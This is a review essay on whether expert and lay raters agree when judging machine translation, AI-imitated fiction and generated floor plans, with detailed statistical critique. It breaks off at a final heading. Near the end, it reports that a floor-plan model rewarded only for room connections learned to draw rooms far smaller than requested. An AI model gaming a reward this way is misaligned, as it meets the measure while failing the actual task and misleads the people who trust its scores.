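The same paper describes a case in which a better procedure changed the result without professional raters. In 2018, raters at WMT scored an English–Czech system above the human translation. The next year, WMT used only original source texts and showed raters the sentences in document order, and the human translation beat the same system. The raters that year were still crowd workers and translation researchers.

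Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, tested new claims of parity from WMT 2019 with translators and other bilingual speakers. The two groups agreed on English–Russian, where translators preferred the human version by 42% to 34% and non-translators by 46% to 36%. For English–German, neither group had a significant preference. The groups disagreed only on German–English, where both translators preferred one of the two human versions to the machine's, while the single non-translator chose the machine's 66% of the time and the human version 19%.

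### Scoring translations by their errors

These studies used few raters and few systems. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, re-evaluated translations from WMT 2020 on a much larger scale. They took 1,418 segments (a segment is one or more sentences) translated from English to German and 2,000 translated from Chinese to English. For each language pair they chose ten versions, including three human ones for German and two for English, and compared four sets of ratings:

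- WMT's original ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100. For English–German they came from 100 researchers and translators. For Chinese–English they came from 115 crowd workers, who compared each translation with a human reference instead of the Chinese source.
- New ratings by crowd workers on a scale from 0 to 6, with 276 workers for English–German and 70 for Chinese–English.
- Ratings on the same 0–6 scale by six professional translators per language pair.
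- Error marking under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) by six other professionals per language pair.

The error types in this version of MQM include accuracy, fluency, terminology and style, and the two main severities are major and minor. A major error may mislead the reader, usually because it changes the meaning. A minor error is one that a reader would notice without being misled. Freitag and colleagues converted the marks into penalty points:

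| Mark | Points |
|---|---|
| Major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Segment too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |
| Neutral remark | 0 |

Raters mark at most five errors per segment, so a segment scores between 0 (perfect) and 25. Suppose a translation tells a patient to take tablets after breakfast instead of before, and contains an awkward phrase. One rater marks both errors (6 points), another marks only the wrong time (5) and the third misses both (0). The segment's score is the average, 3.7. A system's score is the average over its segments, and lower is better.

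The weights are partly a matter of convenience. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking and clear differences between systems. A publisher of medicine leaflets might want a much higher value. The line between minor and major is also a convention. A newer scheme, RATE, has five severity levels. To convert its marks to MQM, *Beyond Prompts* (2026) drops level 1, which covers negligible or arguable errors, and counts levels 2 and 3 as minor and levels 4 and 5 as major.

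The English–German results, in order of MQM score, were as follows.

| Version | WMT rank | Crowd (0–6) | Professionals (0–6) | MQM points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-B | 1 | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human-A | 4 | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| Human-P | 10 | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku | 3 | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| OPPO | 2 | 5.03 | 3.79 | 2.25 |
| eTranslation | 9 | 5.02 | 3.68 | 2.33 |
| Tencent | 6 | 5.06 | 3.77 | 2.35 |
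| Huoshan | 7 | 5.00 | 3.65 | 2.45 |
| Online-B | 5 | 4.95 | 3.60 | 2.48 |
| Online-A | 8 | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

Human-P, which linguists produced by paraphrasing an existing translation as heavily as they could, changed rank the most. It came last in WMT's ranking, fifth in the crowd workers' and third in both professional evaluations, ahead of every machine. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers favour literal translations because they are easier to check against the source. That may explain the fifth place, but the WMT raters who put Human-P last were researchers and translators. WMT also collected fewer than one rating for every two segments, on different documents for different systems, so Human-P may have ranked lower because of which documents were rated.

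For Chinese–English, the original WMT raters were crowd workers, and they put the one human translation they rated last of nine.

| Version | WMT rank | Crowd (0–6) | Professionals (0–6) | MQM points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-A | – | 5.09 | 4.34 | 3.43 |
| Human-B | 9 | 5.03 | 4.29 | 3.62 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5.04 | 4.03 | 5.03 |
| WeChat | 3 | 4.99 | 4.02 | 5.13 |
| Tencent | 4 | 5.04 | 3.99 | 5.19 |
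| OPPO | 7 | 5.07 | 3.99 | 5.20 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 5.11 | 3.98 | 5.34 |
| DeepMind | 6 | 5.07 | 3.97 | 5.41 |
| DiDi | 2 | 4.91 | 3.95 | 5.48 |
| Online-B | 5 | 4.83 | 3.89 | 5.85 |

### Expertise, context and error marking

The move from WMT's crowd ratings to MQM changed several things at once. The 0–6 ratings make it possible to isolate the effect of expertise, because crowd workers and professionals used the same scale and could both read the whole document. The next table gives each ranking's agreement with the MQM ranking (Kendall's τ), calculated from the published results.

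| Ratings | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Original WMT | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Crowd, 0–6 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Professionals, 0–6 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Using professional raters instead of crowd workers changed the ranking a lot for Chinese–English and modestly for English–German. The crowd workers' Chinese–English scores all lay between 4.83 and 5.11, so their ranking depended on small differences.

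For English–German, the crowd workers and professionals gave the best human translation similar scores (5.31 and 5.16), but the crowd workers gave the best machine translation 5.11 and the professionals only 3.95. The crowd workers overlooked the machine's errors more than they underrated the human translator. Under MQM, machine translations into German received over four times as many penalty points for mistranslation as the two standard human versions, but only about twice as many for fluency. A mistranslation in a fluent sentence is easy to miss unless the rater checks it closely against the source. Toral and colleagues cite an earlier study of 11 languages in which crowd workers also scored machine translations higher than professionals did and corrected very little.

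This comparison cannot show whether professionals found more errors because they knew more about translation or because they were more careful. Each segment also had three professional ratings but only one crowd rating. The extra ratings make the professionals' averages more precise but would not lower a machine's average by a whole point.

All four groups in Freitag and colleagues' data had document context, so it cannot explain the differences between them. The best evidence that context matters is the 2018 study by Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, in which professionals found the human translation more accurate than the machine translation only when they read whole articles.

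The two professional evaluations ordered the systems almost identically, so error marking had little effect on the rankings. Freitag and colleagues argue that MQM is better at separating close systems, and point to Tencent and DiDi in the Chinese–English data, which are 0.04 apart on the 0–6 scale and 0.29 apart in MQM points. But the scales differ, so the gaps have to be compared as shares of the distance between the best and worst machine systems, and by that measure the gap only grows from 29% to 35%. A simple scale used by professionals therefore ranks systems nearly as well as MQM, whose main advantage is the detail it gives about errors.

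### Metrics against crowd workers

Freitag and colleagues also report that many automatic metrics agreed with the MQM professionals better than the original WMT ratings did. When only machine systems were ranked, the metrics' average τ with MQM was 0.64 for English–German and 0.44 for Chinese–English. For the WMT ratings, τ calculated from the published ranks was 0.33 and 0.29. Learned metrics did somewhat better than those that match words or characters, although chrF, which matches characters, reached 0.8 for English–German.

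Metrics outperformed crowd workers for only one of the two language pairs, Chinese–English. The English–German WMT raters were not crowd workers. The crowd workers who used the 0–6 scale reached a τ of 0.81 on the same seven German systems, higher than the average metric. On the eight Chinese–English systems, they reached only 0.14.

The metrics also underrated the human translations. When Freitag and colleagues added these to the systems being ranked, the metrics' average τ fell to 0.12 for English–German and 0.16 for Chinese–English. A developer comparing two machine systems in 2020 could reasonably have trusted a good metric over WMT's ratings, but could not have settled the parity dispute with either.

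### Human references since 2022

Machine translation has since improved so much that human translations no longer score higher under professional-style error marking. Kim and colleagues collected the human reference's rank in each WMT campaign that used MQM.

| Year | Language pair | Rank of human reference |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English–German | 1 and 3 of 16 (two references) |
| 2022 | English–Russian | 1 of 16 |
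| 2022 | English–Chinese | 1 of 13 |
| 2023 | English–German | 1 of 13 |
| 2023 | Hebrew–English | 1 of 13 |
| 2023 | Chinese–English | 12 of 16 |
| 2024 | English–German | 6 and 9 of 19 (two references) |
| 2024 | English–Spanish | 8 of 15 |
| 2024 | Japanese–Chinese | 2 of 15 |

In 2024, the human reference ranked first in none of the three language pairs. Crowd workers' inexperience can't explain this, because the ranking used MQM, the method that had revealed the machines' errors in the 2020 data. But the ranks don't show that machines translate better than the best translators. A reference is one commissioned translation and may be a poor one, as the twelfth place in 2023 suggests. It is also ranked against a dozen or more systems, and each additional system raises the chance that at least one will rank above it.

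WMT has kept professional raters but changed how they rate translations. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), professionals used Error Span Annotation (ESA) for all but two language pairs, which were still rated with MQM. In ESA, raters mark errors and their severity but not their type, and then choose an overall score themselves. WMT (2026) planned a contrastive evaluation for 2026, in which raters compare competing translations.

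According to WMT, the references for 2026 are machine output that people have corrected, or that an automatic process has selected and reviewed, instead of the independent human translations used before. The rank of the 2026 references will therefore not show how machines compare with a person who translates from scratch.

### How much trained annotators agree

Trained annotators often disagree about individual errors. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared three independent rounds of human MQM marking from WMT 2023. Agreement on segment scores was well below an α of 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. They also gave four language models the human annotators' instructions. The table gives F1 scores for how well two sets of marks matched, from 0 for no matches to 1 for a complete match.

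| Marks compared | Two human rounds | Best model with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Any overlapping error | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Segments without errors | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The models nearly matched human agreement on major errors but did much worse on minor ones. Both people and models rarely agreed that a segment had no errors, probably because many segments were several paragraphs long and someone usually found something to mark.

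High agreement can also be misleading. In the 2025 ESA data, human raters of translations into Egyptian Arabic had an α above 0.90. About 60% of those translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the wrong variety, and the raters consistently scored them 0 as instructed. Their agreement mostly reflects that one easy decision. The language models were given the same instruction but scored these translations highly, so their agreement with the human raters was negative.

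A ranking of systems can still be useful when raters disagree on individual segments, because many disagreements cancel out in the average. In Freitag and colleagues' Chinese–English data, the strictest professional gave an average of 6.27 MQM points per segment and the most lenient gave 3.50, a difference larger than the gap between the best human and the best machine translation. This difference had little effect on the ranking because each rater judged all ten versions of the same documents. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a ranking with an expected τ of 0.9 against their full data requires about 950 ratings per system for English–German and 3,700 for Chinese–English.

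Disagreement over minor errors matters more as translations improve. In the 2020 English–German data, minor errors made up 44% of the penalty points for the worst machine system and 72% for the best human translation. Today's leading systems make few major errors in many language pairs, so even professional translators' rankings depend increasingly on the minor errors that annotators agree on least.

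## Do general readers and trained writers prefer the same prose?

If trained writers and general readers prefer different stories, it is harder to say that either group has missed something than it would be with a translation. A translator who spots a mistranslation can point to the source text, and most people will accept the correction, but fiction has no source text to check against.

In an early study, crowd workers and English teachers seemed to differ more in how carefully they rated stories than in which stories they liked. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, collected ratings from 1 to 5 for 200 short stories by Reddit users and 200 by GPT-2, an early language model whose stories often drifted away from the prompt. Crowd workers who saw only one kind of story gave both kinds similar scores. Three English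 teachers also rated the two kinds separately, but they scored the human stories clearly higher, with averages of 3.69 against 2.96 for enjoyment and 3.82 against 2.54 for relevance to the prompt.

Crowd workers did notice the difference when they saw a human story and a GPT-2 story side by side, rating the human stories 3.48 for enjoyment and GPT-2's 2.99. Many workers barely read the stories, and on average about 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds per story. The teachers cost only about 30% more than the crowd workers for the same number of stories.

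In *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably* (Porter and Machery, 2024), people without expertise in poetry read poems by ten well-known poets and imitations by ChatGPT. They rated the imitations higher overall, and correctly guessed whether a person or ChatGPT had written a poem slightly less than half the time. Porter and Machery suggest that the imitations were easier to understand. The study did not include trained readers, who might have judged the poems differently.

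### Fifty authors and their imitators

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, gave general readers and trained writers the same texts. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. Nearly all had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the highest degree for practising writers. The writers imitated 50 authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Virginia Woolf, with three writers for each author. For each imitation, they received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and a summary of a real passage, and had to retell that passage in the author's voice in up to 450 words.

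Three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions. The researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 living authors, making a separate model for each author. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained each model to recreate the excerpts from their summaries. They left out of the training data the passage that the model would later retell.

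The 28 writers then served as the trained readers. The general readers were 516 college graduates from the US and UK, hired through an online platform. Everyone compared pairs of passages, one by a human and one by an AI, in random order and without labels. For writing quality, readers chose the better-written passage. For style, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to it. Three trained readers and about 20 general readers judged each pair on each question. This produced 10,920 judgments, 1,440 of them from trained readers.

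### The results in odds ratios and win rates

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a passage that wins 75% of its comparisons has odds of 3. An odds ratio (OR) divides one set of odds by another, in this case the AI passage's odds of winning by the human passage's. If the AI wins a share p of the comparisons, the human passages win the remaining 1 − p, and

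OR = [p/(1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p)/p] = (p/(1 − p))²

An odds ratio of 1 means an even split, and a value below 1 favours the human passages. The ratio is the square of the odds that a reader chose the AI passage, so it makes preferences look stronger than they are. For trained readers comparing human prose with prompted AI, an odds ratio of 0.13 corresponds to a win rate of about 27% for the AI. These readers therefore chose the human passage about 2.7 times as often as the AI passage, though Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the preference as six- to eightfold.

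| AI passages and question | Trained readers: OR | AI win rate | General readers: OR | AI win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Prompted, style | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Fine-tuned, style | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

When the models had only the prompt, general readers preferred the models' passages on quality, while trained readers preferred the writers'. Trained readers chose GPT-4o and Gemini in 19% of quality comparisons each, and Claude in 43%. Claude's 95% interval, 33% to 54%, includes 50%, so trained readers may have found its passages about as good as the writers'.

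After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages on both quality and style. The trained readers' preference on quality is the least certain of these results. Its published interval of 52% to 64% accounts for repeated votes by the same reader, but not for the strong correlation among the three votes on each pair. By the formula for correlated votes given earlier, the 270 votes are equivalent to about 115 independent ones, and the interval widens to 49–67%. The 90 pairs also contained only 30 different AI passages, one per author. The trained readers' preference on style is large enough to remain after the correction for correlated votes.

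*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) addresses the same question but is not an independent replication. It has the same 28 writers, 50 authors and 240 pairs, and the same agreement figures for the trained readers, so the expert votes are almost certainly the same. It uses 131 general readers, five per pair, and decides each pair by majority vote.

By majority vote, trained readers preferred the human passage in 83% of the prompted pairs. That is higher than its 73% share of individual votes because a majority vote counts a 2–1 split as a full win. After fine-tuning, trained readers preferred the AI passage in 62% of pairs and general readers in 69%, which is not a significant difference. In the study with 516 general readers, the gap between the two groups is significant. The second paper adds an analysis of the reasons readers gave for their choices and interviews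 with 21 of the writers.

### What fine-tuning changed

Chakrabarty and colleagues think that trained readers disliked the prompted passages for their recognisable AI style, especially their clichés, and that fine-tuning removed that style. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted pairs, trained readers were much less likely to choose a passage with a high detector score.

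The link between detector scores and readers' choices adds little to the finding that trained readers preferred the human passages. Most human passages scored close to 0 and most prompted AI passages scored close to 1, so the score is nearly the same as labeling each passage human or AI.

To test the role of clichés, the researchers measured the share of words in each passage that were part of a cliché. A language model listed candidates, and two of the researchers independently decided which were real clichés. A mediation analysis then estimated how much of the association between detector scores and readers' choices clichés explained. It multiplied the association between scores and clichés by the association between clichés and choices with the score held constant, then compared the product with the total association between scores and choices.

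Clichés accounted for 16.4% of trained readers' aversion to prompted AI prose. All three measures of style in the analysis together accounted for 25.4%, so about three quarters of the aversion has some other explanation. After fine-tuning, the share for clichés fell to 1.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero. The 16.4% is a correlation, and clichés may not be the cause, because passages full of them may also have flatter characters or weaker endings. To test this directly, researchers could replace the clichés in some AI passages and show both versions to new readers.

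The readers' comments suggest other reasons for their choices. One passage from a prompted model, in the style of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte, compares a stretch of weeks to an overcooked spaghetti noodle. Two of the three trained readers singled out that simile, and one also complained that the ending explained what was already clear. All three preferred the human version to this passage, but they preferred the fine-tuned model's version to the same human one, mainly for its stronger narrative voice.

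The researchers had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned passages, and they generated a new passage when the first one left out part of the content or copied the author's wording. The human passages apparently went to readers uncorrected, since one contains the word "fanatasizing". Copy-editing probably can't explain the AI's large lead on style, but it could account for part of the narrow lead on quality among trained readers.

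The human side of the comparison was also weaker than "expert human writers" suggests. Each writer earned $75 per passage for imitating someone else, and one later described the task as labour done for pay. Chakrabarty and Dhillon left out the famous authors' own passages because readers might have recognised them or found them online. The study therefore compares AI with commissioned imitations, and is little evidence of how it would compare with these writers' own stories. Passages of 450 words also cannot test plot or how a character develops over a whole book.

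### Writers judging their peers

The trained readers judged passages by fellow writers from similar programmes, though never their own. Any shared habits and preferences would have helped the human passages in both conditions. This could explain part of their 73% preference for human prose over prompted AI, but not why they preferred the fine-tuned AI to human prose.

The writers may also have recognised the prompted passages as machine-written. In the interviews, several said they knew how AI prose usually reads, and one remarked that "you want to always be picking the person". In the experiment with crowd workers described earlier, authorship labels shifted votes by about 15 percentage points. If recognition had the same effect here, the AI's share would have been about 42% without it, rather than 27%, and the writers would still have preferred the human passages. The effect could be larger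 for writers, who may care more than crowd workers do about who wrote a text.

In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) studied whether readers could recognise human text and whether they preferred it. Ten students and researchers in language technology, all native speakers of Chinese, Russian or Arabic, chose between a human text and two machine versions, or rejected all three. Overall, they chose the human text about half the time. They usually preferred it on Chinese essays, where they recognised it almost every time. On Arabic tweets and on Russian and Arabic summaries, where they recognised it less often, they chose a machine text at least two thirds of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that people favour human writing when they recognise it and otherwise tend to prefer the machine's.

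The data only weakly support the second half of that claim. Two of the three texts came from machines, so a person choosing at random would also pick a machine text two thirds of the time. Essays and tweets also differ in many other ways. Raters who recognized human writing did not always prefer it. They could identify human answers on a Chinese question-and-answer site almost perfectly, yet three of four preferred the machine's answers to the site's emotional questions, partly because some of the human ones were mean-spirited.

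### Careless votes or different tastes?

Two trained readers judging the quality of a prompted pair chose the same passage roughly three quarters of the time, while two general readers did so only slightly more than half the time. Corrected for chance, agreement on quality (κ) was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. For style, κ was 0.58 among trained readers and 0.10 among general readers.

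Many general readers may have barely read the passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues required a written reason for each choice and excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but two 300-word passages take more than two minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Or the general readers may have read carefully and liked different things than the trained writers did.

Careless voting can't explain why general readers and trained readers had opposite preferences, because random votes pull a win rate toward 50% but not past it. If general readers had shared the trained readers' taste and many had voted carelessly, the AI's win rate on quality would have been between 27% and 50%, but it was 57%.

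The votes on the fine-tuned passages also put an upper limit on how often general readers voted at random. They chose the AI passage as closer to the author's style 80% of the time. Half of any random votes would have gone to the human passage, so at most 39% of the votes could have been random, even if every attentive reader chose the AI every time. If random votes were no more common when general readers judged the quality of prompted passages, removing them would raise κ for those judgments from 0.08 to roughly 0.2, half the trained readers' figure. The remaining gap probably reflects varied tastes and pairs that general readers found about equally good.

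Low agreement between individuals does not make a group's verdict worthless. If κ is taken as the correlation between two readers' votes on the same pair, the reliability of an average over k readers is

R = kκ / (1 + (k − 1)κ)

The combined verdict of 19 general readers with a κ of 0.08 has a reliability (R) of 0.62, compared with 0.68 for three trained readers with a κ of 0.41. Replacing the 19 general readers with 19 others would therefore change the panel's verdicts only slightly more than replacing the three trained readers with three others. Adding general readers would make their verdict more stable, but no closer to the trained readers' verdict.

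### Experts who disagree

Trained readers' agreement on quality rose to 0.67 for the fine-tuned passages, few of which the detector recognised as AI-written. The readers also agreed on which of these passages were better than the human ones, so they evidently shared more than a dislike of obvious AI prose.

Experts do not agree this well on every question. The English teachers in the study by Karpinska and colleagues agreed fairly well on whether GPT-2's stories were relevant to the prompt (α = 0.54), but no better than chance on how enjoyable the stories were (α = −0.01 for the human stories and −0.07 for GPT-2's). The MFA readers may have agreed more partly because they chose between two passages, which doesn't require readers to use a five-point scale in the same way.

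Some disagreement between experts is error. Two of the teachers reviewed 60 stories they had disagreed on most. In about 20% of cases, one of them contradicted their own earlier rating. After discussing the rest, they reached a consensus on 80% of the stories, and the remaining differences came from how strict each teacher was. Discussion can correct an oversight, but it can also lead one person to defer to a more confident colleague.

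Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, argue that disagreement between experts can also reflect real differences in professional judgment. Nine experts in language technology and IT scored machine-written business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. The researchers then tried to get a small language model to predict each expert's scores. Without any information about the experts, the model matched one expert's scores exactly 34% of the time and another's 2% of the time.

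Lin and colleagues then trained versions of the model on information about each expert. Adding the expert's own written criteria to a description of their background made the predictions worse for seven of the nine experts. The researchers conclude that experts judge partly by standards they cannot put into words.

Other explanations are possible. The experts wrote down their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have been rationalising, and a small model may use such descriptions badly. An expert can also look easy to predict because their most common score is the one the model gives by default. The uneven accuracy therefore doesn't measure how much the experts disagreed with each other. But if their criteria are partly unspoken, giving lay raters an expert's checklist will not make them judge as the expert does.

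### The audience or the craft

On one side of the dispute, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon argue in their discussion of copyright that prose should be judged by the people it is written for. American courts consider, among other things, whether a use of copyrighted books harms the market for them. That harm depends on buyers, and general readers are closer to the book-buying public than MFA students are. They also cite a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI's.

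Paid participants who compared passages did not choose to read authors such as Marilynne Robinson, and people who buy literary novels may have tastes closer to those of the trained readers. Even with 86,000 participants, the newspaper quiz was limited to people who chose to take part and passages the newspaper selected. Neither test measured whether anyone would buy or finish an AI-written book.

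Defenders of the craft standard can point to the reasons readers gave. General readers mostly praised clear prose that flowed well and was easy to follow. Trained readers wrote longer explanations, quoted particular lines and discussed how the narrator's point of view or an image worked. One general reader complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for very long sentences. Shorter sentences might have pleased that reader more, but they would have made the imitation worse. Training is a clear advantage on the question about style, because the original sets a standard.

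There is less reason to favour trained readers' judgments when they rate quality, because they have no original to compare the text with. They agree with each other more, but people who attended similar programmes may have learned the same preferences. One of the writers compared the uniform voice of AI with the "homogenizing impulse of American MFA programs". The writers also did not always apply the standards they defend. After learning that an AI had written passages they preferred, one writer admitted that they had looked mainly for readability and worried that they had chosen the easier text over the more original one.

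Other writers responded that the value of writing lies outside the text, in the author's intention or in writing as a way of thinking. If they are right, a blind comparison cannot measure that value, even with skilled readers, because it hides whether the text had an author. Blind tests are still the right way to find out which passage reads better, but a reader can accept the result and still want books written by people.

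If researchers combine the two groups' votes into a single figure, the winner depends on how they weight the groups. When all votes on the quality of the prompted passages count equally, the AI wins 53% of them, because general readers cast 86% of the votes. When the two groups count equally, the AI wins 42%. It is more informative to report the groups separately and say which readers the prose is meant for.

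## Do designers and ordinary viewers judge images and floor plans alike?

Architects and lay raters have agreed on which floor-plan generators are clearly better. There is much less evidence on whether they agree when two generators are close in quality, partly because studies that recruited both groups have averaged their answers. Disagreement would matter because a floor plan that only architects dislike may be a bad place to live, whereas a story can please its readers even if trained writers dislike it. For example, a drawing can have neat walls and plausible room sizes even though the only way to the balcony is through a bathroom.

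### Students and architects in House-GAN

House-GAN generates a layout of rectangular rooms from a bubble diagram, a sketch in which each circle is a room and each line joins two rooms that should be next to each other. Nauata, Chang and colleagues (2020) compared its layouts with those of four other generators and with real plans from a Japanese property database. Twelve graduate students and ten professional architects each judged 75 pairs, and both groups ranked House-GAN behind the real plans and ahead of every other generator.

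The two groups agreed on an easy ranking, and might not agree on a harder one. Three of House-GAN's four rivals did much worse, scoring between −0.49 and −0.62 on a realism scale from −1 to 1, while House-GAN scored 0.15. The only close rival, a simpler graph network (GCN) that the researchers had built for comparison, scored 0.11. If the pairs were spread evenly, the ten architects compared House-GAN with GCN about 50 times, which is enough to reliably detect a win rate of about 70% but not a smaller lead.

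Nauata and colleagues also show three House-GAN layouts that architects rated worse than the real plan. In one, people could reach a balcony only through bathrooms, and a closet was inside the kitchen. Another split the kitchen into two disconnected spaces. The researchers chose these examples and explained the ratings themselves. They report only the architects' ratings of these layouts, so the students may have noticed the same problems.

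### What the automatic measures counted

Besides human judgements of realism, the study used two automatic measures. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), used as a measure of variety, compared colour-coded drawings of the layouts with drawings of real plans. Graph edit distance compared the connections in each layout with those in the bubble diagram by counting the fewest changes, such as adding or removing a room or a connection, needed to turn one diagram into the other.

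Suppose a client wants the living room connected to the kitchen, bathroom and bedroom, and the bedroom connected to a balcony. If the generated plan attaches the balcony to the bathroom instead, one connection is missing and one is extra, so the distance is 2.

| Measure | House-GAN | GCN |
|---|---|---|
| Human realism (higher is better) | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| FID, 4–6 rooms (lower is better) | 9.4 | 17.0 |
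| FID, 10–12 rooms | 11.6 | 22.7 |
| FID, 13 or more rooms | 20.1 | 31.5 |
| Graph edit distance, 4–6 rooms (lower is better) | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Graph edit distance, 10–12 rooms | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Graph edit distance, 13 or more rooms | 10.8 | 3.7 |

House-GAN was far ahead on FID, GCN was ahead on graph edit distance, and people rated the two almost equally. All three results could be right, because FID depends on how varied a whole collection is, which people can't see by comparing two layouts. Graph edit distance measures whether a layout follows the client's request, and a layout that ignores the request can still look like a real home.

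Neither automatic measure could detect most of the problems that Nauata and colleagues list. Their version of graph edit distance treated two rooms as connected if they were less than 8 pixels apart in a 256-pixel drawing, whether or not a door could join them. A bathroom larger than the living room did not affect the distance, and a missing connection to a spare closet counted as much as one to the only bathroom.

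### Scoring "equally good" and "equally bad"

Raters in the House-GAN study could call a layout better, worse, equally good or equally bad. A layout scored +1 for "better" or "equally good" and −1 for "worse" or "equally bad". When raters compare systems A and B, A's average score is therefore

score(A) = P(A better) + P(equally good) − P(B better) − P(equally bad)

This score mixes preference with absolute quality. Suppose raters prefer A in 40% of pairs, prefer B in 20%, and call A and B equally bad in the other 40%. A scores −0.2, although it wins twice as often as it loses. If the raters had called those ties equally good, A would have scored +0.6 with the same wins and losses.

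The problem disappears when researchers subtract one system's score from the other's in the same comparisons, because both systems receive the same points for a tie:

score(A) − score(B) = 2 × [P(A better) − P(B better)]

Nauata and colleagues used this difference for their tables of head-to-head results, so those tables measure preference correctly, but the overall realism scores of 0.15 for House-GAN and 0.11 for GCN do not. These scores mean that House-GAN received a favourable verdict in 57.5% of its comparisons and GCN in 55.5%. With about 550 comparisons per system, the gap is 11 verdicts, which could easily be chance.

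Researchers can still offer the "equally bad" option if they report its share separately from the win rate.

### Pooled panels

A year later, the successor system, *House-GAN++* (Nauata, Chu and colleagues, 2021), added doors and non-rectangular rooms. Ten architects and ten amateurs (engineers and graduate students) chose the more realistic layout or declared a tie. Ties now counted 0, which fixed the scoring problem. But the published scores average the two groups together.

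In the first test, raters preferred the generated layout to the real plan in only 6% of pairs and called 20% ties. In another test, the researchers drew the generated layouts as clean floor plans and kept only those that matched the bubble diagram exactly, about 10% of them. Raters then preferred the generated layout in 25% of pairs and the real plan in 43%, and called 32% ties. The researchers concluded that even professional architects struggled to tell the two apart.

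The pooled figures do not support that conclusion about architects. If each group cast half the votes, the same totals could come from two very different panels:

| Group (hypothetical) | Generated better | Tie | Real better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architects | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Amateurs | 40% | 34% | 26% |
| Both | 25% | 32% | 43% |

In this example, the architects clearly prefer the real plans and the amateurs prefer the generated ones. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the average doesn't rule it out. Publishing the two groups' votes separately would have required no new data.

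Realism scores from different papers are also hard to compare. House-GAN's score is 0.15 in its own paper, 0.0 in the House-GAN++ paper and −0.95 in a 2026 comparison. The first two scores are averages over several opponents, but they differ in their rules for ties and their training data. The third apparently comes only from comparisons with real plans, which are much harder to beat.

### Volunteers who had never designed a floor plan

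That 2026 comparison comes from *Generative Floor Plan Design with LLMs via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, by Lara, Milios and colleagues. They trained a language model to write floor plans as lists of coordinates. They then used reinforcement learning to reward plans that had the requested connections and total area, with no reward for plans with overlapping rooms. For each request, the model wrote ten plans, and a program kept the one with the least overlap, breaking ties by choosing the plan with the fewest connection errors.

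This selection accounts for much of the system's accuracy. Eight-room plans had an average graph edit distance of 1.89 with one attempt per request and 0.15 with ten. The human comparison therefore tests the model and the selection program together, which is fair as long as users get both.

Forty postgraduate volunteers with no experience designing floor plans each compared ten generated plans with real ones. Out of 400 answers, the generated plans received about 11 more votes than the real ones, which gives a realism score of 0.028 and a win rate of 51.4% with ties counted as half a win. If the answers are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the win rate is about 46% to 56%, so these volunteers had at most a slight preference either way.

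The instructions limit what we can conclude about quality from this result. The researchers told volunteers that doors were in fairly arbitrary places even in the real plans, and declined to explain what "realistic" meant. Door positions determine whether someone has to walk through a bathroom to reach a balcony, so the volunteers had a reason to ignore this kind of fault. Architects given the same instructions might have ignored the doors too.

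People without architectural training can spot such faults when they look for them. Lara and colleagues considered adding synthetic houses to their training data but rejected them after inspecting the layouts. Some used a bathroom as a corridor between the kitchen and a bedroom, and in others people would have to walk through several bedrooms to reach the last one. Lay raters may therefore judge a plan very differently if someone asks them to imagine walking through it.

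The project also shows that a model can score well on a measure without producing a usable home. When the researchers rewarded only the connections between rooms, the model learned to draw rooms far smaller than requested. The connections still matched the request almost perfectly, as measured by graph edit distance. Adding a reward for total area discouraged the tiny rooms. The rewards still did not cover daylight, emergency exits, circulation or building codes, and Lara and colleagues warn that a good score does not mean a plan is ready to build.

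### Judging a plan by how people would use it

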